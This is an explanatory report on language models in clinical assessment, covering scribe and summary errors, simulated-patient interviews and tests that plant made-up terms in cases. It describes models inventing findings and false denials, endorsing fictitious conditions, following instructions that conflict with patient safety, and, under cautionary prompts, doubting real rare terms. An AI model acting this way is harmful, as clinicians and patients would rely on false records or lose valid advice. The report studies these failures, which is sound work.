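# Hallucination and multi-turn dialogue failure in language models used for clinical assessment

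## How a diagnosis is made in conversation, and where language models enter it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are now used in clinical assessment, the process of finding out what is wrong with a patient. They draft visit notes, suggest diagnoses to doctors, answer people who describe their symptoms at home and, in some research systems, conduct the whole interview. Hallucination is a model's tendency to state things that nothing supports. Multi-turn dialogue failure is a loss of accuracy when a model receives the facts piece by piece over a conversation instead of all at once. Both matter in medicine because clinicians base diagnoses on small reported facts, most of which come from conversation.

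### From complaint to decision

A 34-year-old woman tells her doctor that she has felt tired and low for two months. Clinicians call this opening statement the chief complaint. Many conditions could explain it, and the doctor starts a mental list of them: a depressive episode, an underactive thyroid, anaemia, heavy drinking, a reaction to a recent divorce, or the low phase of bipolar disorder. This list is called the differential diagnosis, and the doctor spends most of the rest of the consultation shortening it.

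The doctor does this by taking a history, and a good question distinguishes between conditions on the list. "Have you ever had a week when you hardly needed sleep and felt full of energy?" separates bipolar disorder from depression alone. If she says yes, the doctor asks how long the spell lasted and what she did during it. If she says no, the doctor may ask about her periods, her weight and whether she feels the cold. Earlier answers also change what later ones mean. Weight gain points towards the thyroid in one patient, but towards a side effect in another who mentioned a new medicine earlier.

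The clinician then gathers findings that do not depend on the patient's account, from her pulse, thyroid gland and blood tests. In psychiatry, the clinician also does a mental status examination, which is a structured observation of appearance, speech, mood, thought, perception, cognition and insight. If a patient says she is fine, but in a flat, slow voice with her eyes on the floor, her manner is evidence against what she says.

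A doctor can stop asking questions before reaching certainty, once no further question would change the next step and the dangerous possibilities, above all suicide risk, have been considered. The next step may be a diagnosis, a test, a referral or a second appointment. For language models, a premature answer is a diagnosis given before the deciding evidence has appeared, and abstention is declining to choose a diagnosis because the evidence or the options do not support one.

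Psychiatrists rely on conversation more than other doctors do. *MoodAngels* (2025) notes that psychiatry lacks objective diagnostic tools and that its disorders share many symptoms. Psychiatrists instead use agreed written criteria from two manuals. These are the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, now in its fifth edition (DSM-5, or DSM-5-TR in its revised text), and the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases*, which covers all of medicine and is now in its eleventh revision (ICD-11). For a major depressive episode, DSM-5 requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, one of them low mood or loss of interest; ICD-11 adds hopelessness to the list and requires five of ten. The manuals sometimes lead to different diagnoses. A person with three months of psychotic symptoms can meet the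 ICD-11 definition of schizophrenia, which requires one month, but DSM-5 requires six months and would classify the condition as schizophreniform disorder. When a study scores a model against a reference diagnosis, the one it counts as correct, the score can therefore depend on which manual the study uses.

Developers can load a diagnostic manual into software fairly easily. Wang and Jiang (2026), in *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders*, built a database of disorders and symptoms from DSM-5-TR. But a manual only lists what must be true of the patient, and the clinician has to find out whether it is. *MentalBench* (2026) supports this distinction, finding that models knew the DSM-5 criteria well but that their performance collapsed when patients' own accounts replaced professional summaries.

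### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers set these probabilities by training the model on a very large amount of text, and then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers.

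A model's context window is the text it can take into account at any step. In a medical conversation, the window holds the developer's instructions, any records the clinic has loaded, and every message so far from both sides. A turn is one message and the reply to it. At each new turn the software supplies the whole transcript again, because a plain chat model keeps no other record of the patient. Windows are now much longer than any consultation, so space is rarely a problem, but the model can still give a fact the wrong weight. A detail from the third turn may not have its proper effect in the twentieth. The model's own early guesses also stay in the transcript beside the patient's statements, and later output may be fitted to those guesses too.

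A language model's basic procedure for generating text does not compare each sentence with its source. Notes on chest pain very often contain the words "denies shortness of breath", so a model drafting such a note will give those words a high probability whether or not anybody asked about breathing. Usually the transcript outweighs this tendency. When it does not, the unsupported statement reads exactly like a true one, because its fluency comes from the patterns of medical writing and does not depend on whether it is true of this patient. An invented finding is a symptom, sign, test result or history item that a model states although nothing in its source supports it. An omission is a clinically relevant fact that is in the source but missing from the output.

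Many authors use "hallucination" more broadly. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any misleading medical content from a model, including wrong doses and faulty reasoning. In one example, physicians checking a model's answers about published hospital cases marked a single finding, an "irregular pulse" that the model had wrongly reported from the emergency department. Step-by-step reasoning and searching for sources both lowered the rate of hallucination in the models of early 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini, but neither eliminated it.

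### Four roles

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a visit and drafts the record; related tools summarise an existing chart. Of the doctors who read the draft, only the one who was in the room can correct it. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 28% used AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes and 28% used it for chart summaries (O'Reilly 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools* reports that 62.6% of American hospitals using Epic, a widely used records system, had adopted such tools as of June 2025. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) found that, in one academic health system, the tool was used in 20.1% of visit notes by the end of March 2025, eleven weeks after more than 2,400 clinicians received it.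 These figures are compatible because a hospital can count as an adopter while most of its notes are still typed by hand.

**Advising clinicians.** A doctor describes a patient and asks what the matter might be. The model typically receives a written case, or vignette, which presents a complete description all at once, using facts a trained person has already chosen. O'Reilly puts use for assistive diagnosis at 17%. The AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* puts overall use in practice at 81%, up from 38% in 2023, though the survey asked about AI of every kind, not only language models.

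When a model talks directly to patients, no clinician stands between it and the person who acts on its answer. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026. They found that 34% used chatbots for health, 25% to work out what was causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. A May poll by the health policy organisation KFF (2026) put monthly use at 29%, up from 17% two years before. An earlier KFF poll (2026) found that 16% of adults had asked an AI tool for mental health information or advice in the past year. Only 42% of those people followed up with a mental health professional.

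In an interview for a psychiatric assessment, the model has to obtain the facts itself by asking questions in a multi-turn conversation. This report calls a test of this kind a "consultation" when a model asks the questions. Among routine services, those in England have come closest to this. *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025), an evaluation by NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments, describes Limbic Access, a chatbot that collects symptoms and questionnaire scores before a person's first appointment. About 40% of the NHS's talking therapy services used it in July 2025. The company, Limbic, now reports 45% and more than 500,000 patients. NICE calls it an AI chatbot and does not specify whether it uses a language model. Under the NHS's own manual, only a clinician can name a person's problem, and only in a full assessment.

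The American Psychiatric Association's *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026) found that 20% of psychiatrists in the United States and Canada used AI for notes, 12% used it for administration and 40% did not use it at all. None of these surveys counts interviews that a language model conducts alone, which probably remain rare outside research. Even in research, many studies of "assessment" have the model score an interview conducted by a human. In *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, specialists interviewed 101 people with cancer, and three models then rated the same items. A model that scores interviews well may still be poor at deciding what to ask.

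### Three weaknesses, and the simulated patient

Ozgun, Donatelli and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Psychotherapy*, name three weaknesses of language models: hallucination, difficulty with multi-turn dialogue, and a "limited ability to capture nuanced mental states". They take these as a premise, citing earlier work, and their experiment did not measure the three separately. *Reasoning Is Not All You Need* (2025) also cites two studies in which models did significantly worse in multi-turn clinical dialogue. In *MentalHospital* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a much newer model, still covered a simulated patient's chief complaint far more fully than the mental status.

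If a model invented a spell of sleepless energy for the tired 34-year-old woman, her diagnosis would change from depression to bipolar disorder. If she really had had such a spell, a model that handled the conversation badly might settle on depression before it came up. A model that misjudged her mental state could believe her when she said "I'm fine" and miss how ill she was.

Researchers usually test a model in conversation by having it talk to a simulated patient, a second language model instructed to answer as a patient from a hidden case record. In Ozgun and colleagues' system, the record gives a main disorder, optional secondary symptoms, and details such as age, recent life events and coping style. The simulated patient must speak in the first person, stay consistent with the record and never name the diagnosis. A therapist model then asks the 23 questions of a standard DSM-5 screening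 questionnaire, which covers 13 areas from depression to substance use, rephrasing each one in conversational language. Finally, a diagnostician model receives the transcript, retrieves the five most relevant passages of DSM-5, and writes a diagnosis with its reasons. The disorder in the record serves as the reference diagnosis. Researchers can produce thousands of such conversations without using real patients' data. Ozgun and colleagues generated 8,000 with four models, but could not tell how closely they resembled real ones.

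The models, all small or middling by the standards of late 2026, did worst where the woman's case is hardest. Three of the four had F1 scores below 3% on adjustment disorder, the DSM-5 name for an outsized reaction to a stressful event, and often labelled it depression. F1 combines how many cases of a disorder a model finds with how often it is right when it names that disorder. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Saba had the best marks for interview quality, about 4.3 out of 5, but the lowest overall F1 scores, 65% and 63%. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, interviewed less well and reached 77%. Another language model marked the interviews. Each model played all three parts in its own conversations, so the scores mix skill at diagnosis with skill at acting the patient.

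The paper describes one of its printed rationales as "an ideal explanation following the standard criteria". In it, QwQ-32B's five numbered steps lead to a diagnosis of provisional schizophreniform disorder, based on three weeks of hearing voices, the absence of a long mood episode, a normal toxicology panel and the client's remark that the voices were not real. DSM-5 requires at least two characteristic symptoms and an episode of at least a month, and the printed steps establish neither. The toxicology panel is also odd, since the screening questions do not cover laboratory results and the paper shows no remark by the client about a test. The panel may have come from the transcript, or the model may have invented it. A busy clinician would read only the rationale and could not tell which.

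### Counting findings and counting errors

The harm a false finding does depends on how useful a true one would be for diagnosis. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 80 of 100 people with bipolar disorder answer yes to the question about sleepless energy, as do 10 of 100 people with depression alone.

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who have the finding: 80%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease who lack the finding: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
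- The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the finding occurs in people with the disease than in people without it: 80% divided by 10%, or 8.

A "no" multiplies the odds of bipolar disorder by about 0.2 (20% divided by 90%), so it counts against the diagnosis. A "yes" multiplies the odds by eight, and if a model invents a "yes", anyone who believes the note will raise their estimate of the odds by the same factor.

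Error rates are hard to compare across studies because they use different denominators, such as sentences, notes or patient records. If 100 visit notes have 50 sentences each and 1% of sentences contain an invented finding, 50 of the 5,000 sentences are faulty. If these errors fall at random, a given note has a 39% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and the record of a patient with five such visits has a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). If the errors instead cluster ten to a note, only five of the 100 notes are affected.

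Figures of 1%, 5%, 39% and 92% can all come from a model with the same error rate per sentence. A study that reports 1% per sentence therefore does not show that its model is safer than one with 39% per answer. Converting between the two figures requires knowing the length of the text and roughly how the errors cluster.

There is no common standard for judging model output. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care Settings*, reviewed 71 studies in which people judged model output and found six different indicators of reliability, from accuracy to consistency. The panels generally had five or fewer judges, and researchers often wrote their own scoring rules.

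## Invented and missing findings in clinical notes and summaries

Writing a note should be the easiest of the four roles for a language model, because the facts are already in the transcript or the chart, the model doesn't have to choose questions, and a doctor is supposed to read the result before signing it. Researchers can also check a note more directly than a diagnosis, by comparing it with its source.

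### One hundred emergency visits

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, randomly selected 100 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, by adults who did not need admission. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 each condensed the doctor's note, typically about 800 words, into a discharge summary. The researchers instructed the models not to add information that was missing from the note. Both OpenAI models were June 2023 versions, so the figures are a historical baseline.

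Two emergency medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) compared each summary with its note, section by section, and marked three kinds of error. An inaccuracy was a statement that conflicted with the note. A hallucination was a statement about something for which the note gave no correct value. An omission was a missing fact that the reviewer thought the summary needed. The residents' first judgements matched more than 90% of the time. They matched least often on omissions, where doctors' preferences differ most.

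GPT-4's summaries contained an inaccuracy in 10% of cases, a hallucination in 42% and an omission in 47%. The figures for GPT-3.5-turbo were 36%, 64% and 50%. Only 33 of GPT-4's 100 summaries and 10 of GPT-3.5-turbo's had no errors.

Few of the hallucinations behind the 42% figure were invented findings. The reviewers' comments on GPT-4 add up to 48 hallucinations. Fifteen were plausible words, such as "headache", that GPT-4 put in blanks left when the hospital removed identifying details from the notes before releasing them for research. Another 27 concerned aftercare, for example an appointment with a rheumatologist that nobody had arranged, or a warning about when to come back. Much of this advice would have suited the patient. The reviewers classed only one of the 48 as an invented symptom, tenderness over the carotid artery in the neck. When Williams and colleagues excluded the gap-filling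 and the invented follow-up advice, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%.

The inaccuracies also included false findings. One patient had a negative result on the HINTS examination, a set of bedside eye tests that helps tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem in dizzy patients. GPT-4's summary gave the result as positive.

Hallucinations and inaccuracies were most common in the plan, the part of a summary that describes the next steps. Omissions were most common in the physical examination (20% of GPT-4's summaries) and the history of the complaint (10%), the parts a later diagnosis relies on. GPT-4 left out a heart murmur, a known blood clot in the lung and, in one case, the concern that the patient had overdosed on Tylenol.

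A senior emergency physician then scored each GPT-4 error for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The mean was 0.57, with hallucinations averaging 0.42, omissions 0.67 and inaccuracies 0.70. Three errors scored 4 or more, meaning possible permanent harm. Two were omissions: one summary left out a stroke alert, and another left out an eye pressure measurement. The third had the highest score, 6. The patient had a migraine, but GPT-4 filled a blacked-out gap with a diagnosis of vertigo, "likely due to a stroke". Only one physician did the scoring, and the scores reflect potential rather than observed harm, since no one acted on the summaries. Charts in a working hospital have no blacked-out words, but recorded consultations can contain inaudible answers, and scribes have filled those gaps in the same way.

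### Errors per sentence, and what the prompt changes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4, again in a June 2023 version, to write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They tested 18 combinations of prompt and workflow on 25 consultations each, producing 450 notes. Two doctors from a group of 50 read each note, looking for sentences the transcript didn't support and relevant transcript sentences missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. All the authors worked for Tortus, a company that makes an AI scribe.

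Invented content appeared in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%), and 84 of these inventions were major. The notes omitted relevant facts from 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions were major. Each note averaged about 0.4 invented statements and 3.8 omissions. Inventions were more likely to be major than omissions (44% against 17%), but there were more than three times as many major omissions.

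This seems to contradict Williams and colleagues, whose physician gave hallucinations the lowest harm scores. The likely reason is that the hallucinations were of different kinds. In the emergency summaries, most were gap-filling and routine advice. In Asgari and colleagues' notes, 30% were negations, in which the note denied something clinically relevant from the consultation. A reader who was not at the consultation has no way to know that the denial is wrong.

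The 1.47% is also an average over good and bad setups. In one setup, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Its 25 notes contained 54 of the 191 invented statements. Compared with a plain structured prompt on the same task, major inventions rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. The first step probably made mistakes that the second could not correct, because the second worked from the list rather than the conversation.

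A revised prompt asked for all important negative findings, required a statement on drug allergies every time, and let the model write "unknown" where the transcript left a point unclear. Major inventions fell from 4 to 1, and major omissions from 24 to 10. In a separate series, where the model filled in fixed fields for an electronic record, rewriting the prompt three times cut major omissions from 61 to none, while inventions fell only from 4 to 3.

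These gains are real, but the counts are tiny, and the developers rewrote prompts after seeing the errors on the same small set of consultations. A prompt tuned until it omits nothing from 25 conversations may do worse on new ones. The experiments do show that the same model's error rate can differ several-fold depending on the software around it, so a hospital can learn little about a product built on GPT-4 from a published error rate for GPT-4.

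Asgari and colleagues also had clinicians write notes from the transcripts and checked these in the same way. The clinicians' notes contained slightly more inventions but fewer omissions than the model's.

### Sides, vessels and test scores

Some details are especially easy to get wrong because the alternatives are equally plausible. In a mechanical thrombectomy, a doctor threads a catheter into a blocked brain artery and pulls out the clot causing a stroke. Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, further trained seven small open models on 1,900 German reports of this procedure from the Charité hospital in Berlin and tested them on another 100. Radiologists then read the summaries from the best four, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral, BioMistral and Gemma 2 with seven to nine billion parameters.

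Each of the four models invented something in 23 to 25 of its 100 summaries. About 45% of the inventions were the wrong side of the brain and 31% were the wrong vessel. When a model named the side, it was right only 70% to 79% of the time. Eminovic and colleagues suggest that the repetition of sides and vessel names in such reports encourages models to combine them wrongly. That fits how the models generate text. "Left" and "right" are about equally likely to follow "reopening of the" in reports in general, so a model can choose reliably only by reading the particular report correctly.

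The opposite problem arises where one alternative is much more common. In an example from Eminovic and colleagues, the patient had a bleed during the procedure, but all four models left it out and described the intervention as free of complications, presumably because most of the training reports ended that way. These models were small even by 2025 standards, and larger ones would probably do better. But the false statement makes the omission harder to catch, because it gives the reader no reason to check, as they might if the summary didn't mention complications at all.

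Models can also invent numbers. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-2 extracted cognitive test results from patients' notes. GPT-4 invented 3 scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory and orientation, and LLaMA-2 invented 27. The final analysis covered 710 notes, so even LLaMA-2 did this rarely. The comparison favours GPT-4 because the reference answers were its own output after human correction. Though rare, these errors are serious, because a score of 21 suggests cognitive impairment while a score of 29 does not, and a reader can't tell from the score alone whether anyone gave the test. Only two of the 11 studies in the review counted inventions.

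### Scribes in clinics and audits

The studies described so far tested models on stored text. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports a pilot in live use at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer doctors used a commercial AI scribe to draft 7,545 visit notes and rated 356 of them, usually on the day of the visit. They found omissions in 18% of the rated notes, hallucinations in 11.5% and, in 9.3%, things said in the visit that the scribe had misattributed or wrongly included. One note contained a false statement that the patient had diabetes, and another attributed a spouse's anxiety medicine to the patient.

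Nineteen of the 356 notes (5.3%) had a serious error, meaning one the doctor rated 4 or 5 on a danger scale from 0 to 5. Nine of the 41 hallucinations and 7 of the 64 omissions were serious, so a hallucination was again about twice as likely to be serious. If the rated notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a serious error.

There is little evidence on how many of those errors survived into the signed record. According to the vendor's editing figures for 960 of the notes, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. An untouched note may have been correct, since 68% of the rated notes drew no complaint, and an edited note may still contain the error. Taylor reports no comparison of signed notes with recordings and does not say whether the untouched notes were the good ones. Work on correlating the vendor's figures with the doctors'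 ratings was still under way. The ratings depended on the doctors' memory of the visit, so the 5.3% also leaves out any mistake that a doctor failed to notice.

Regulators and governments nonetheless lean heavily on the signature. In the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), auditors examined how the Canadian province had chosen the scribes that it offers to doctors. The purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals marked the resulting notes. Of the 20 scribes that won approval:

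- 9 invented content, including "no masses found" where nobody in the recording had mentioned masses;
- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed;
- 17 missed key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one recording, and 6 did so in both.

These figures count products that made an error at least once in two attempts, so they do not give a rate per note. They suggest that errors were normal across the market and that psychiatric details were unusually easy to lose. Accuracy was worth 4% of the marks in the competition, compared with 30% for a business presence in Ontario, and there was no pass mark, so a scribe could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. Stephen Crawford, the provincial minister responsible, responded that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor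 general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). The approved scribes did not require doctors to confirm that they had reviewed the notes, but Supply Ontario has agreed to look into making that confirmation mandatory.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed audit of commercial products. The team ran the same 142 consultations through three scribes, mostly in August 2026, and obtained 565 notes. The consultations were recorded British and American encounters or scripted scenarios. None involved a real patient, and no clinician corrected the drafts. A language model searched every note and flagged 5,898 possible errors of some importance. Two other language models from different developers then tried to refute each one, and a third reviewer broke ties. This left 618 errors in 177 notes (31.3%).

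None of the three scribes had access to a patient record, so all of them guessed at names and sex. The figure falls to 24.8% when these guesses and invented calendar dates are excluded. Some of the remaining errors bear directly on diagnosis. Two products recorded what patients reported by telephone as examination findings, as if a doctor had observed them. One attributed a maternal grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother, which would raise the estimate of the patient's own risk. Another repeatedly left out the diagnosis the clinician stated aloud.

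An ambient scribe converts speech to text and then writes the note from that text, so some of these errors may arise before the language model starts writing. Speech recognition software can get a word wrong, and it can also produce fluent sentences that nobody spoke, particularly during silence or noise. In one of Fox and colleagues' recordings, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies. The note listed a definite allergy to aspirin, a drug that doctors give early in a suspected heart attack. Either the transcription or the note-writing step could have introduced this error. Elsewhere, Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine, which looks like a speech recognition error.

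The one product that received written transcripts had verified errors in 21% of its notes, compared with 40% and 42% for the two that received audio. This is consistent with transcription adding errors, but the products differ in many other ways, and Fox and colleagues warn against ranking them.

Human notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's own study, in which raters marked hallucinations in 31% of its notes and in 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. In controlled comparisons, though, clinicians have tended to write better notes than AI scribes. A Veterans Health Administration study compared 11 scribes with 18 clinicians on standardised visits, and UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

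### Why the commonest errors are not the most dangerous

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites a review of 30 such studies in which reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only one of the 30 analysed the risk to patients. The rates vary partly because the models and tasks differ, and partly because reviewers apply different standards for what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues measured the effect of the standard by having the same model review 1,295 of their candidate errors twice. It confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. Their headline figure of 31.3% comes from the strict end of that range and is probably too low, because two clinicians reviewed 13 candidates that the strict reviewers had rejected despite rating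 them important, and judged all 13 to be real errors.

A second problem is that a simple count treats all inventions alike. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, tested how much this matters in orthodontics. Between 26 May and 2 June 2026 they put 100 questions to five models: GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3. They sorted the inventions by how they would affect a clinician who believed them. A made-up treatment protocol could change the patient's treatment, a made-up appliance would waste time on a futile order, and an untraceable reference would make the answer harder to check but leave the advice unchanged.

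Of 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one invention, and 65 (13.0%) contained one that could change treatment. Across models, the share of answers with any invention ranged from 73% to 100%, but the share with one that could change treatment ranged only from 10% to 16%. The differences in the overall rate came mostly from how the models cite references. Llama 3.3 gave about eleven references per answer, nearly half of them untraceable, while Claude Opus 4.5 gave three, 16% of them untraceable.

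The study has two weaknesses. First, Allaf and Ozcan drew the boundaries between the tiers themselves, and when they tried other boundaries, the gap between the two rates shrank from about sevenfold to as little as twofold. Second, 45 of the 100 questions deliberately included a made-up detail, and these questions produced nearly all of the dangerous answers, so neither rate describes ordinary use. The study still supports the narrower conclusion that a drop in the overall rate can come entirely from fewer harmless errors, which a buyer looking only at that rate would miss.

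The errors in the scribes' notes also varied in importance by type. Fox and colleagues found 44 cases in which a scribe turned a phrase like "yesterday" into a specific date, and the reviewing models rated 2 of them as highly important. The models gave the same rating to 33 of the 42 cases in which a scribe recorded history taken remotely as an examination.

Invented content is often harmless, partly because models fill gaps with the most probable text, which is usually something ordinary like a standard warning or a routine follow-up. An invention does harm when a decision depends on it, as with an allergy, the side of a stroke or the presence of a warning symptom. Such points are a small part of any note, but an ordinary phrase like "no swelling" can be an invention about one of them.

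### One false denial, two visits

In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues replayed, the examination found swelling and redness in a patient's inflamed knees, but the scribe's note recorded both as denied. No real patient was involved, but in practice a busy doctor could sign such a note without noticing the error, and the patient could be harmed.

Swelling helps to separate inflammatory joint disease, such as rheumatoid arthritis or gout, from ordinary wear. Suppose the patient sees a different doctor three weeks later, after ibuprofen has brought the swelling down. The second doctor finds sore knees with no swelling and reads in the earlier note that there was none then either. Wear now looks like the best explanation, so the doctor does not order blood tests for inflammation or refer her to a specialist. If the swelling returns a month later, whoever sees it will take it for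 a new problem and date the disease from the wrong month. The likelihood ratio of the missing sign determines how far each judgement should shift, but all shift in the same direction.

The second doctor's own note will probably include a line such as "no swelling at either visit", which looks to a third reader like two separate observations. Sorin and Klang (2026) argue in *AI Scribe Safety* that evaluations should therefore keep tracking notes after they are signed. Later clinicians copy a signed note forward, summarise it in referrals and take codes from it, and other AI tools use it as input. Sorin and Klang give no data on how often errors spread this way, and copying was already spreading mistakes through electronic records before AI scribes existed.

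Signing also changes which errors a check can detect. While the note is a draft, anyone with the recording can show that the false denial was invented. Once the doctor signs the note, it becomes the source for later summaries. A language model that accurately summarised the patient's chart would repeat the denial, and a reviewer comparing the summary with the chart would mark it correct.

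## What models do with a false detail planted in a case

A language model can question a false denial in a signed note only if something else in the record, or general medical knowledge, contradicts it. Several research groups have deliberately written false details into cases to test whether models question them. The researchers know in advance which detail is false, so scoring depends much less on expert opinion than it does in an audit of notes.

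Anything the model adds to the planted detail counts as hallucination, such as an explanation of what an imaginary test measures or what its result means for the patient. The detail itself does not count, because it is in the source the model received.

### One made-up term per case

For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 fictional cases at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, and physicians checked them. Each case contained one made-up laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. The cases came in short and long versions with the same medical content. Six models answered with default settings, with a cautionary prompt, and with a temperature of zero, which makes a model always pick the most probable next token. The experiment produced 5,400 answers.

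According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), an answer counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the made-up detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. An answer passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail as possibly wrong, or left it out. The last criterion is lenient, because an answer that omits the made-up detail doesn't warn the doctor that it is in the record.

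At default settings, the models hallucinated in 66% of cases on average. GPT-4o did best, at 53%. A distilled DeepSeek model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) did worst, at 82.7% according to Medical Economics, which explains why some reports say 82% and others 83%. Omar and colleagues give a range of 50% to 82% "across models and prompting methods", but that range must exclude the runs with the cautionary prompt, where GPT-4o's rate was far below 50%. Short cases produced slightly more hallucinations than long ones, possibly because a made-up term is a larger share of the text in a short case.

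### From a name to a treatment

Language models added medical details to the name of a made-up eye condition, bixonimania, which researchers had put online instead of writing it into a case. By April 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was describing it as "intriguing and relatively rare". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* gives the symptoms as sore and itchy eyes after a long time at a screen, which many people have.

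Once a condition has a cause, a management plan follows easily. If blue light causes bixonimania, the obvious advice is to reduce screen time and perhaps wear filtering glasses. That advice is harmless for tired eyes and would not seem odd to a reader. The harm comes if the person actually has an infection or an allergy and goes home satisfied with the wrong explanation. Every step after the false first one is reasonable given the step before it.

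This follows from how models generate text. Medical writing that names a syndrome nearly always describes it and rarely says that it does not exist. A model given an invented name is therefore likely to continue with a description, based on the parts of the name.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) found evidence that the wording of a question matters as much as what the model has learned. The study recombined pieces of real terms to make more than 60,000 terms and names absent from a collection of 3.4 billion documents, such as "urodynamic carotid stenosis" (urodynamic tests examine the bladder, and the carotid is an artery in the neck). On a subset of about a thousand medical, scientific and legal terms, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash treated the term as real 6% of the time when asked whether it existed and 42% of the time when asked what it meant. The newer model was no better than the older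 Gemini 2.5 Flash, which showed a similar gap, at 3% and 33%.

A doctor who asks for help with a case is in effect asking the second kind of question. Omar and colleagues put a made-up sign among ordinary findings in their cases and asked the models to interpret them.

### What a warning buys, and what it costs

The cautionary prompt was a one-line warning that the information provided might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. It lowered the average hallucination rate by a third, from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o, the best model, still hallucinated in 23% of cases with the prompt, though its rate fell by more than half from 53%. Eyal Klang, one of the senior authors, described the prompt as cutting errors "nearly in half", which is more than the average reduction.

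Lowering the temperature to zero did not significantly improve the results. If a description of the imaginary condition is the most probable continuation, always choosing the most probable token will produce that description more reliably.

*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a newer experiment from the same institution, in which researchers gave 20 open-weight models 601 cases with instructions that conflicted with the patient's safety. Brief reminders to verify or escalate cut harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, a proportional improvement similar to that in the earlier experiment, and 19 of the 20 models improved. The cases tested whether models would follow an unsafe instruction rather than whether they would accept a false finding. The researchers also ran the same prompts ten times each, and the model's choice changed category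 between runs in about a fifth of these sets. A hospital that tries a planted detail once and gets a sceptical answer therefore learns little about how the model will respond next time.

Warnings can also make models doubt true details, a drawback that Omar and colleagues' headline rates don't measure. All of their cases contained an invented detail, so a model that challenged every unfamiliar term would have scored perfectly. In a real record most details are true. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) makes this criticism of tests of false premises in general, and finds that weak premise-checking makes answers to ordinary questions worse. Jung and Gonen found that the models that most often declined to explain invented terms also declined more often to explain real ones. Refusal rates for invented terms correlated strongly with those for rare real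 terms (0.78) and only weakly with those for common terms (0.31). A warning strong enough to make a model doubt a made-up syndrome will probably also make it doubt a real one that few papers describe, and patients with that syndrome are among those who most need their doctor to consider it.

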